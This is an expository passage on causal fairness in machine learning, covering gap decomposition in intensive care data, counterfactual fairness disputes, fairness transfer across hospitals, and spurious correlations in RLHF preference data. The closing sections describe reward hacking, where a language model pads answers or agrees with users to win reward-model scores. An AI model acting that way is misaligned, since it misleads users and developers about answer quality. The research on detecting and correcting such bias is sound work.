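*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) presents a general framework for splitting observed gaps into these effects. Its standard graph groups the variables into the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. An analyst has to decide which group each variable belongs to but does not need to know every arrow among the confounders or among the mediators. The framework first separates the spurious part of the gap from the total effect of A, then divides the total effect into direct and indirect parts.

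*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) applies this decomposition to deaths after admission to intensive care. The figures are the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, in percentage points, with signs arranged so that the three parts add up to the gap:

| Comparison | Gap | Spurious | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: non-Indigenous minus Indigenous | −0.4 | 1.8 | −2.7 | 0.5 |
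| United States: White minus African-American | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 1.0 |

The raw gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. The indirect effect raised deaths among minority patients, while the spurious part reflected more deaths among majority patients, as would happen if they were older.

More surprisingly, the direct effect favored minority patients. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* summarizes the proposed explanation as selection, in which people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with less severe, preventable conditions. On that account, being Indigenous is not itself protective. The direct effect is the association that does not run through a recorded mediator or confounder, so it includes the influence of anything the graph leaves out. The result is still useful because it suggests looking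 at primary care, which a comparison of death rates would not have done.

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) extends the method to survival over time, using intensive care records from Australia and New Zealand. Again, large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, leaving a gap close to zero. The indirect effect shrank as time passed.

Whether a gap counts as discrimination can depend heavily on where a variable sits in the causal graph. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyzes a gender gap of about 17 percent in income data. It attributes most of the gap to a spurious effect through a variable called "relationship" and finds no substantial discrimination. But in census data of this kind, "relationship" usually records household roles such as husband or wife, which do not cause a person's gender. If gender instead affects household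 role, and that role affects income, much of the "spurious" gap is an indirect effect of gender. Whether it is discrimination would then depend on whether that path is considered fair.

*A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* gives a hiring example in which education makes people less religious and more employable, so education is a confounder. One could equally assume that some religious communities discourage higher education, which would make education a mediator. Adjusting for education would remove a spurious effect in the first case, but part of the effect of religion in the second.

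### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claimed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, one of the simplest group criteria, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, rejected this equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

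The first half of the claim holds when a prediction depends only on noise terms that are independent of A, because the prediction is then independent of A too. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley case, even with a hidden common cause of department and admission. Berkeley's decisions were therefore unfair under the main definition, however each department behaved. Kusner and colleagues give a path-dependent version in their appendix for such cases. The condition can fail, as in the lending example, where a score that uses age can be counterfactually fair and still have a gap of 1. Kusner and colleagues would exclude some such cases by also protecting the causes of a protected attribute, such as a mother's race, but this would not cover every variable correlated with A.

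The converse does not always hold. Fawkes and Evans proved that decisions can be independent of group membership without being invariant to changes in it. For example, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving half of each group, yet every decision would reverse if the applicant's group changed. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that such an algorithm can be repaired by modifying it, but this does not make the original algorithm fair.

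Their experiments raise a more practical problem for counterfactual fairness. Two simple benchmark methods, which preserve the order of individuals within each group, were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on several datasets. The counterfactually fair score in the lending example also preserves this order, since it adds 5.5 points to everyone in the disadvantaged group. Matching people by their rank within each group would give the same result without a causal graph. The graph would matter if disadvantage affected people differently, for instance by taking 2 points from some applicants and 9 from others, because correcting for it would then change the order within the group.

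### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

That change of order raises another objection. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers college admissions with stakeholders who value academic preparation and, to differing degrees, diversity. They may disagree about how many students to admit from each group, but within a group they all prefer the better prepared. A policy that rejects a well-prepared applicant and admits a less prepared one from the same group is therefore worse in every stakeholder's view.

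Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies designed to satisfy common causal criteria almost always have this kind of flaw, in that some other policy would suit every such stakeholder better. "Almost always" here has the mathematical meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible share of the possible distributions. Under one prominent criterion, the college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

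Suppose admission depends on group and test score, and belonging to the other group would have changed a student's score by an unpredictable amount. Counterfactual fairness then requires the student's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores the student might have had in the other group. For the student with the best chance, the average can be that high only if every one of those scores carries the same best chance. If any score in one group could have been any score in the other, every student must have the same chance of admission, as in a lottery.

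The lender in the earlier example avoids this outcome because disadvantage lowers everyone's score by exactly 5.5 points, so each applicant has a single counterfactual score. In practice, counterfactual scores are rarely that certain, so the objection is hard to dismiss as a technicality.

A defender of causal criteria can answer that the theorem assumes stakeholders who care about who is admitted and not about why. The theorem doesn't cover someone who objects to race influencing a decision even when a policy that allows this would admit a better-prepared and more diverse class. This answer supports using causal criteria to describe what is unfair. It is a weaker defense of imposing one exactly as a constraint on a policy, since the people the policy is meant to help might prefer one that violates the criterion.

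### Whether anyone can change race or sex alone

The second step of the calculation for the lender's applicant set A = 0 and left her noise terms unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that nothing in the world corresponds to this step. They dispute modularity, the assumption that mechanisms can change separately. Applied to sex, modularity treats it as a trait that a person has independently of education, jobs and treatment by others, and that then causes them.

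In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, moving diagonally is part of being a bishop in chess, not an effect of it, so a piece that moved like a rook would not be a bishop. At Berkeley, the expectation that women would study some subjects and not others was arguably part of what it meant to be a woman in 1973. If so, there is no clear meaning to asking what would happen if sex changed while such expectations stayed fixed, or the reverse.

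Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem. To apply counterfactual fairness, someone has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and decide what makes one close to the actual world. If a Black applicant had been white, she might have had the same parents, the same income or the same neighborhood, and a model could make different predictions for these versions of her.

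Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They treat a variable such as race as a summary of complicated events, and an intervention on it as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. They think denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive, and they point to experiments that randomize the names on job applications.

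Those experiments are good evidence for the direct effect, because an experimenter can change an employer's perception of race. They are weaker evidence for the 2-point effect through qualifications and the 3-point effect through postcode. Estimating these two effects requires a claim about how an applicant's whole life would have gone if their race had been different, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies most strongly to such claims.

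### Swapping names and pronouns in language models

An auditor can easily repeat the experiment with names on a language model by submitting the same résumé twice under different names and comparing the answers. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of consistency a requirement. If "she" replaces "he" in a request for a recommendation letter, the model should produce a letter with equivalent meaning, apart from legitimate differences relevant to the task.

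The results of such audits can depend heavily on details of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested LLM hiring decisions using prompts with realistic context, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective. Simple instructions against bias had worked in plainer prompts, but with this context interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men.

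Because the auditor chooses the name, no hidden variable can link it to the rest of the résumé. The audit therefore needs far fewer assumptions than the Berkeley analysis or the intensive care study. But because everything else in the résumé stays the same, it measures only the direct effect of the name, which corresponds to the 0.5 in the lending example. A model could pass the audit and still reproduce the 5 points that run through qualifications and postcode. A name can also suggest age, class or religion, so the measured effect may not come from perceived race or sex alone.

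A central issue in a lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions was which applicant characteristics to hold fixed when estimating the effect of race. The plaintiffs' expert modeled past decisions and calculated that an Asian-American applicant with a 25 percent chance of admission would have a 36 percent chance if he were white and otherwise identical. Harvard's expert built a model that included more characteristics, such as interview performance, and the disparity disappeared. If race influences how interviewers rate applicants, holding that rating fixed removes part of the effect in dispute.

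Binkyte and colleagues make an exception for legitimate differences, which raises the same question. They count gender-dependent disease risks as legitimate, so a model that gives medical advice may answer a man and a woman differently. Someone still has to decide which differences are relevant to a recommendation letter.

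## When a fair predictor is also a robust one

Group membership sometimes predicts an outcome only because of how the data was collected. Ignoring membership then makes a model fairer and keeps it from relying on a correlation that may not hold in other data. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its output for a person would be the same had they belonged to another group. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, such a predictor is also the most accurate one in an unbiased population.

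### Fair on biased data, most accurate on unbiased data

The theorem assumes that the association between the label Y and the protected attribute A is purely spurious, meaning that, given A, only the part of the input that A does not affect is informative about Y. It also assumes that nothing else in the model causes A, and that the training data come from a selection process that does not operate in the target population.

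Among all counterfactually fair predictors, take the one with the lowest expected loss on the training data. According to the theorem, no predictor of any kind has a lower expected loss in the target population if either of these conditions holds:

- Selection depends on the label and A, and each label is equally common in the training data and the target population.
- Selection depends on A and on inputs that cause the label.

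The loss must reward accurate probabilities, as squared error does.

Here is an invented case of selection on the label. A disease affects half the people in each of two groups. In both groups, 80 percent of sick people and 20 percent of healthy people have a blood marker. A clinic's records cover 450 sick and 50 healthy people from group a, but 50 sick and 450 healthy people from group b. The most accurate rule for these records ignores the marker and calls everyone in group a sick.

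| Rule | Accuracy in the records (%) | Accuracy in the population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | 90 | 50 |
| Marker only | 80 | 80 |

The fair rule is 30 points more accurate in the population, but someone who looked only at the records would conclude that fairness reduces accuracy by ten points.

Without selection, A adds no information about the label beyond what the unaffected part of the input provides, so the best predictor in the target population uses only that part. The rest of the proof shows that P(Y | unaffected part) is the same in both distributions. Selection that depends on inputs and A cannot change this probability. Selection that depends on the label and A does not change it either, by the same reasoning as for anticausal data under correlation shift, because P(unaffected part | Y) stays the same and the theorem assumes that P(Y) does too. Without the assumption about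 P(Y), the predictor can be wrong. If only 10 percent of the population had the disease, 31 percent of people with the marker would be sick, but the predictor trained on the records would still estimate their risk at 80 percent.

### One graph for each group criterion

Ordinary data cannot confirm counterfactual fairness directly, but if we know the causal graph, a group criterion that we can check may stand in for it. Anthis and Veitch give one graph for each of the three main criteria:

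| Source of bias | Path between the unaffected part, the label and A | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Unaffected part → true label → recorded label ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Unaffected part → label → selection ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | Label ← unaffected part → selection ← A | Calibration |

A counterfactually fair predictor uses only the unaffected part, so each match follows from how that part relates to A.

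Suppose the label is measured with error because race affects whether the police record a crime, though not whether someone commits one. The part of the input that race does not affect is then independent of race, and so is any prediction based only on that part, so the prediction satisfies demographic parity. It can still violate equalized odds, which compares people with the same recorded label. That label is a collider, because both race and actual behavior affect it, and conditioning on a collider creates dependence between its causes. Among people with no recorded crime, for example, those from a heavily policed group are more likely to be innocent, so a fair predictor would give them lower average risk scores.

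With selection on the label, the unaffected part and A are dependent only through the label, so they are independent once the label is held fixed. This gives equalized odds, as in Veitch and colleagues' selection case. In the clinic's records, the marker rule flags 74 percent of group a and 26 percent of group b because of the clinic's selection, but it still satisfies equalized odds.

With selection on predictors, a bank might have records only for people who chose it because of their finances and their group. The label and A are then dependent only through the unaffected part. Holding that part fixed makes them independent, which gives calibration.

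The proof of the calibration result assumes that fixing the prediction also fixes the whole unaffected part, which is true of some predictions but not of a yes-or-no decision. Suppose 70 percent of customers with medium savings and 90 percent of those with high savings repay their loans, whatever their group, and the bank approves both. If selection leaves 100 medium and 300 high savers in group a, and 300 medium and 100 high savers in group b, then 85 percent of approved customers repay in group a and 75 percent in group b. The decision depends only on savings and is counterfactually fair, but it is not calibrated, although the predicted probabilities of 70 and 90 percent are.

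Inferring counterfactual fairness from a group criterion relies on faithfulness, meaning here that the effects of A on the prediction do not cancel exactly. Fawkes and Evans' examples of predictors that satisfy independence but not invariance involve such cancellations. These may be rare in nature, but a training penalty that encourages independence also encourages them. Meeting the right group criterion is therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness if someone trained the model to meet it.

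### A test with simulated bias

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on the Adult dataset, which contains census records for predicting income. They gave each person a random value of A, with both values equally likely. To simulate an effect of A on the inputs, they set the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8 for people with A = 1. They used these data as the target population and made three biased training sets from them, one for each graph.

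They compared an ordinary model that uses A with a counterfactually fair one. The fair model asks the ordinary model for two predictions per person, one with A set to 0 and one with A set to 1, and averages them using the groups' shares of the target population. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Source of bias | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, target | Fair, target | Trained on the target |
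|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| Selection on the label | 87.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 |

With selection on the label, the fair model did as well on the target as a model trained on the target, but it beat the ordinary model by only about one point. With selection on predictors, A adds no information once the other inputs are known, so the two models barely differ. The theorem does not cover measurement error, and in that case the fair model did much worse than the one trained on correct labels.

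In each case, the fair model met the matching criterion to within half a percentage point and missed the other two by between 8 and 82 points. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how often real biases fit one of the graphs, because the researchers built each bias to fit its graph.

The averaged model can also differ from the best fair predictor in the theorem. In the clinic's records, for people with the marker, an ordinary model would estimate a 97 percent risk in group a and 31 percent in group b. The average is 64 percent, but the true figure is 80 percent. Averaging gives the same yes-or-no answers here but less accurate probabilities.

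### Health costs as a biased label

A well-known case of a biased label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs as a stand-in for their needs. But because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

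The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The usual checks could easily have missed this difference. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that such models predict costs equally well for both groups. A check for demographic parity would even have suggested that the algorithm favored Black patients, who made up about 12 percent of the sample and 18 percent of the program.

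The structure resembles the measurement-error graph, with need as the true label and cost as the recorded one. But in that graph, fairness corresponds to demographic parity only if A has no effect on the true label. Black patients in this hospital were sicker on average, so equal selection rates would have been the wrong goal.

Relabelling, which means training on a different outcome, addresses the cause more directly. The averages for the two groups show how much the choice matters:

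| Possible label | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $7,540 | $8,442 | 12% |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.2 | 1.9 | 58% |

A model trained to predict chronic conditions would therefore tend to rank Black patients higher than one trained to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity completely would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but a new label may not remove all of it. Diagnoses also depend on access to care, since undiagnosed conditions do not appear in the records.

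Choosing a better label doesn't have to require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. The paper reports that samples of this size are enough to find the least biased label.

### Fairness that does not transfer between hospitals

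In the theorem, the training data and the target population differ only in selection. Hospitals usually differ in more ways. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which a fairness gap stays the same in a new setting:

- The gap in demographic parity stays the same if the distribution of the model's inputs within each group does.
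- The gap in equalized odds stays the same if the distribution of inputs does among people with the same group and label.

Both follow from the definitions, because each gap compares averages of the model's output over these distributions. A new camera that produces different images would violate both conditions.

The researchers trained a model on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in the United States to recognize skin conditions. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. On new American cases, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points, so the model looked fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it differed by up to 12.86 points.

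To find out why, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues assumed a causal graph. For each variable in it, they reweighted the data so that its direct causes had the same distribution in both countries, then checked whether the variable still differed. Age, the frequency of some conditions and the images all still differed. The Colombian patients were older, for example, and the typical case of one condition in older women had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. Because so many mechanisms changed, neither condition for transfer held.

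Another of their experiments shows that correcting a model in one setting can make it less fair in another. They trained a model to predict which patients in general intensive care units would stay longer than three days, then applied it to cardiac units at the same Boston medical center. Accuracy initially differed between age groups by about 7 points in both settings. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalized odds cut this difference to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, where the gap in equalized odds also rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

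An alternative is to use only features that satisfy the conditions for transfer, but in the intensive care example no feature satisfied them.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four protected attributes, six training methods, 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds. The training methods included ERM, group DRO and a form of domain-adversarial training that used the protected attribute in place of the domain. The researchers then tested the models on images from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

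The fairness measure was the difference between groups in how often the model missed a disease. For an enlarged heart, ERM models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and domain-adversarial training could close this gap at the training hospital while keeping overall performance similar.

A model's fairness at the training hospital in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured across age groups, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 across models. For detecting collapsed lung, with fairness measured across combinations of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had a positive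 one below 0.5. Overall diagnostic performance did transfer well in every case.

A gap between groups' error rates can appear in a new hospital because the change affects one group more. Yang and colleagues tested an ordinary ERM model from a California hospital at the Boston one. Its rate of wrongly classifying sick patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, so the gap grew from 0.1 points to 3.2. Equalizing error rates in California could not have prevented this, because they were already nearly equal there.

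Fairness and robustness did align in one respect. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model using only data from the training hospital in Boston. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, models whose internal features contained the least information about the protected attribute were fairer on average than models chosen for the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Domain-adversarial training did best among the training methods. The extremely small p-values for these comparisons appear to come from tests on 1,000 resampled averages, which can make even a slight difference look certain.

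The result suggests removing demographic shortcuts, though Yang and colleagues would keep legitimate uses of a protected attribute, such as using sex to predict breast cancer.

### Conflicting demands for invariance

In their 2026 position paper, Binkyte and colleagues propose that such trade-offs arise because each goal requires a model to stay the same under a different kind of change. Fairness requires stable predictions when the protected attribute changes, and robustness requires stable performance when the environment changes. Privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record make little difference to the model. Accuracy on the training data conflicts with these goals because it rewards the use of any correlation.

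They argue that these demands conflict most when training imposes them on every dependence in the data. A causal graph makes it possible to block only the paths that someone judges unfair or unstable. To illustrate this, they simulated 6,000 hospital patients, some of whom return within 30 days of leaving. Whether a patient returns depends on the sum

1.5 × lab result + 1.5 × insurance type + 0.2 × age group + hospital policy + noise

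Age group is the protected attribute, and it affects lab results and insurance type. The researchers treat its effect through lab results as legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through insurance as unfair. Each hospital also leaves an artifact in its images, but the artifact does not affect whether patients return. The researchers use one of the three hospitals only to test robustness.

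| Method | Inputs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Age, lab result, insurance, artifact | Nothing |
| Privacy | The same | Adds noise to every input |
| Fairness | Lab result, insurance, artifact | Penalizes differences between age groups |
| Partly causal | Lab result, insurance, artifact | Varies insurance and trains for the worst of six hospitals, four of them extra |
| Fully causal | Lab result, hospital | Drops the other inputs |

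The fully causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, while the partly causal model scored best on robustness. The fairness penalty nearly eliminated the use of insurance in predictions but also weakened the legitimate effect of lab results, which lowered accuracy. The privacy noise also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still partly infer a patient's insurance because lab results and insurance both depend on age.

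Several of the fully causal model's advantages follow from the design. Explainability was measured as the share of variation in predictions that came from lab results and the hospital. The model had no other inputs, so its score was perfect by definition. Fairness and privacy both depended on how much the predictions used or revealed insurance, so dropping insurance improved both. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge these points, and also that they used one set of coefficients and did not test how the results depend on it.

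The accuracy result is harder to interpret. Insurance strongly affects whether patients return, so dropping it should make predictions less accurate. But the fully causal model was the only one given each patient's hospital as an input, and hospital policy affects the outcome. A better comparison would give every model this input. The hospital input did not help with robustness, since data from the two training hospitals contain no information about the third one's policy.

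A single hand-picked synthetic model can show that a correct graph sometimes lets one change serve several goals, but not how often real problems have such a graph or what happens when the graph is wrong.

The simulation's equations also imply a conflict between fairness and robustness. The worst-case guarantee for causal prediction requires using all the causes of the outcome, including age and insurance, but fairness here requires dropping both. The simulation doesn't show this conflict because every hospital has the same mix of ages and the same link between age and insurance. If a new hospital had fewer patients with the higher-risk insurance, the fair model would predict too many returns, while a model that used every cause could adjust.

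## Misleading correlations in the preference data of language models

The hospital algorithm in the previous section predicted costs because the records did not measure need directly. Developers of language models face a similar problem. They want good answers, but what they can record is which of two answers a person chose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into training in three steps:

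1. People see a prompt with two candidate answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
3. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

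Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is ERM with pairs of answers as the examples. The third step maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

Spurious correlations can do more damage in preference data than in a classifier's training data. A turtle classifier has no influence on which photographs people take, but a language model writes the answers that the reward model scores, and training pushes it toward whatever scores highly. If the reward model overrates some feature, answers with that feature become more common, which researchers call reward hacking.

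### How a reward model learns to reward length

Length can be connected to people's choices in more than one way:

- Quality → choice: people choose an answer because it is accurate or relevant.
- Quality ← thoroughness → length: a thorough answer tends to be both better and longer, so length accompanies the choice without affecting it.
- Length → choice: some people mistake a long answer for a careful one.

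Formatting and agreement with the user can replace length in this graph. For instance, people may like bullet points or being told they are right.

A reward model can learn to reward length even if the people who compare answers never consider length. In an invented example, people compare 160 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, which is also the longer one in 120 pairs. The reward model can't check facts, but it detects signs of accuracy that point to the more accurate answer 75 percent of the time, whichever answer is longer.

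| | People chose the longer | People chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer looks more accurate | 90 | 10 |
| Shorter answer looks more accurate | 30 | 30 |

People choose the longer answer 90 percent of the time when it also looks more accurate, and half the time when the shorter answer looks more accurate. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures gives an answer 1.1 points for looking more accurate and 1.1 for being longer. A language model could therefore gain as much by padding its answers as by making them look more accurate. If the signs of accuracy were right 95 percent of the time, they would be worth 2.9 points, but length would still be worth 1.1.

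*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the same mechanism, with a hidden variable that drives both quality and length. The simulation is built so that length has no effect on preferences. An ordinary reward model still gives length a positive weight, while a causal estimator brings that weight close to zero.

Real preference data may contain both kinds of link. In the 700,000 comparisons that Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used in *RRM*, the longer answer was chosen about 60 percent of the time. They also show that if quality and length were perfectly correlated, no one could tell from the comparisons whether length affects the choice.

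### Unreliable choices

Data-centric work asks what the recorded choices mean before asking how to model them. Yeh and colleagues examined part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used collection in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. They found six sources of unreliability:

- plain mistakes
- subjective questions that lack context
- different criteria, such as whether a follow-up question is better than a direct answer
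- different thresholds for the same criterion
- two harmful answers
- two answers that are wrong or irrelevant

When the researchers' own annotators disagreed, the main reasons were thresholds (37 percent), criteria (29 percent) and subjectivity (28 percent). When they agreed that both answers were bad, 39 percent of the cases involved harmful suggestions and 36 percent involved misinformation or irrelevance.

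Preference choices counted as mistakes can be debatable. In one conversation about date ideas, a user praises board games and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen answer keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests other activities. Yeh and colleagues count this choice as a mistake, but "others" could also mean other board games.

Pairs in which both answers are bad matter most for spurious correlations. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to choose at random or go by inconsequential details. These forced choices could strengthen the link between the label and details such as length and formatting. Adding that option would be simpler than correcting the reward model afterward.

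### When people judge answers to their own prompts

Companies often collect preferences during ordinary use, when a person types a question, sees two answers and picks one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this creates confounding, because the person influences both which answers appear and which one is chosen. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer them. A reward model trained on these choices may learn that anyone who asks a technical question wants jargon, including a patient. Assigning prompts to people at random would break the link between their expertise and the questions.

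Anthropic-HH has an extreme form of this problem. People who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while people who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of the data, in which every pair of responses has synthetic labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied how often the type of prompt matched the judge's standard, from 50 percent (random assignment) to 100 percent (the original data).

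They compared three reward models, all of which knew the judge's standard. The basic model treated it as another input. The two-headed model learned one representation of the text and a separate score for each standard. The adversarial model added a penalty that discouraged this representation from revealing the standard, as in domain-adversarial training. Accuracies on mismatched pairs, such as ordinary requests judged for harmlessness, were:

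| Prompts that match the standard in training (%) | Basic (%) | Two-headed (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 70 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 90 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The adversarial model helps as long as training includes some mismatched pairs. Without any, all three models do little better than chance, although they score between 64 and 68 percent on matched pairs. The training data then contain no evidence about how someone concerned with harmlessness would judge an ordinary request.

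Two genuine qualities can also be hard to separate. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and tested reward models on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation between the qualities in training | Accuracy on similar data (%) | Accuracy when the qualities conflict (%) |
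|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

The decline occurs because only pairs in which the two qualities favor different answers show how much each quality counts, and such pairs become rarer as the correlation rises. If the differences between the answers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of these pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half at ρ = 0 but only 14 percent at ρ = 0.9. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63.

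Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing how researchers collect preferences, for example by generating pairs of answers that differ in one feature or by asking people to explain their choices. Explanations could also indicate what standard a person used to judge the answers, which real datasets rarely record. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests explanations on simulated robot tasks and reports that more comparisons barely helped the standard methods, which kept relying on spurious features, while its own method benefited from the extra data.

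### Pairing answers with unrelated prompts

RRM, short for robust reward model, works with comparisons that already exist. It targets features that have nothing to do with the prompt, such as length, bold type and stock phrases. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Take its chosen and rejected answers, and add both answers from each of two other prompts drawn at random.
2. Pair each on-topic answer with each off-topic one, and label the on-topic answer the winner.
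3. Pair the off-topic answers with each other, and label each pair a tie.

This turns every original comparison into 14 new ones. The reward model from the invented example would give the longer of two off-topic answers a 75 percent chance of winning, other things being equal, but the correct probability for a tie is 50 percent. Training on ties therefore penalizes the model for rewarding length. Liu, Xiong and colleagues kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the originals, this left 2.4 million comparisons.

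They started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model, and tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Hard chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

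Liu, Xiong and colleagues present a proof that training on the added pairs removes any effect of prompt-independent features. But a reward model could fit all the new labels by rewarding length only in on-topic answers, and training on the original comparisons would still encourage this. The method also does little to stop the model from rewarding agreement with the user, because whether an answer agrees depends on what the prompt claims. At most, it can discourage stock phrases such as "you are right".

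### Changing one quality at a time

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds comparisons that show what the reward model should care about:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse, and the better version becomes the winner.
3. The researchers pair the same two versions with an unrelated question and label them a tie.
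4. They discard new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

The third step is meant to offset side effects of rewriting, for example when a clearer version is also longer. Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance, but the language model has to identify the right qualities.

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the new answers. They tested Bradley–Terry models, which score each answer separately, and pairwise models, which read both answers and pick one. Average RewardBench accuracies, in percent, were:

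| Base model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Much of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety questions, and on hard chat Crome did worse than RRM in three of these four comparisons. Part of the lead seems to come from Gemini's knowledge. When a smaller open model replaced Gemini as the rewriter, the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model scored 85.2 percent, which halved its lead over RRM. RRM only reshuffles existing answers, so it gains nothing from a stronger rewriter.

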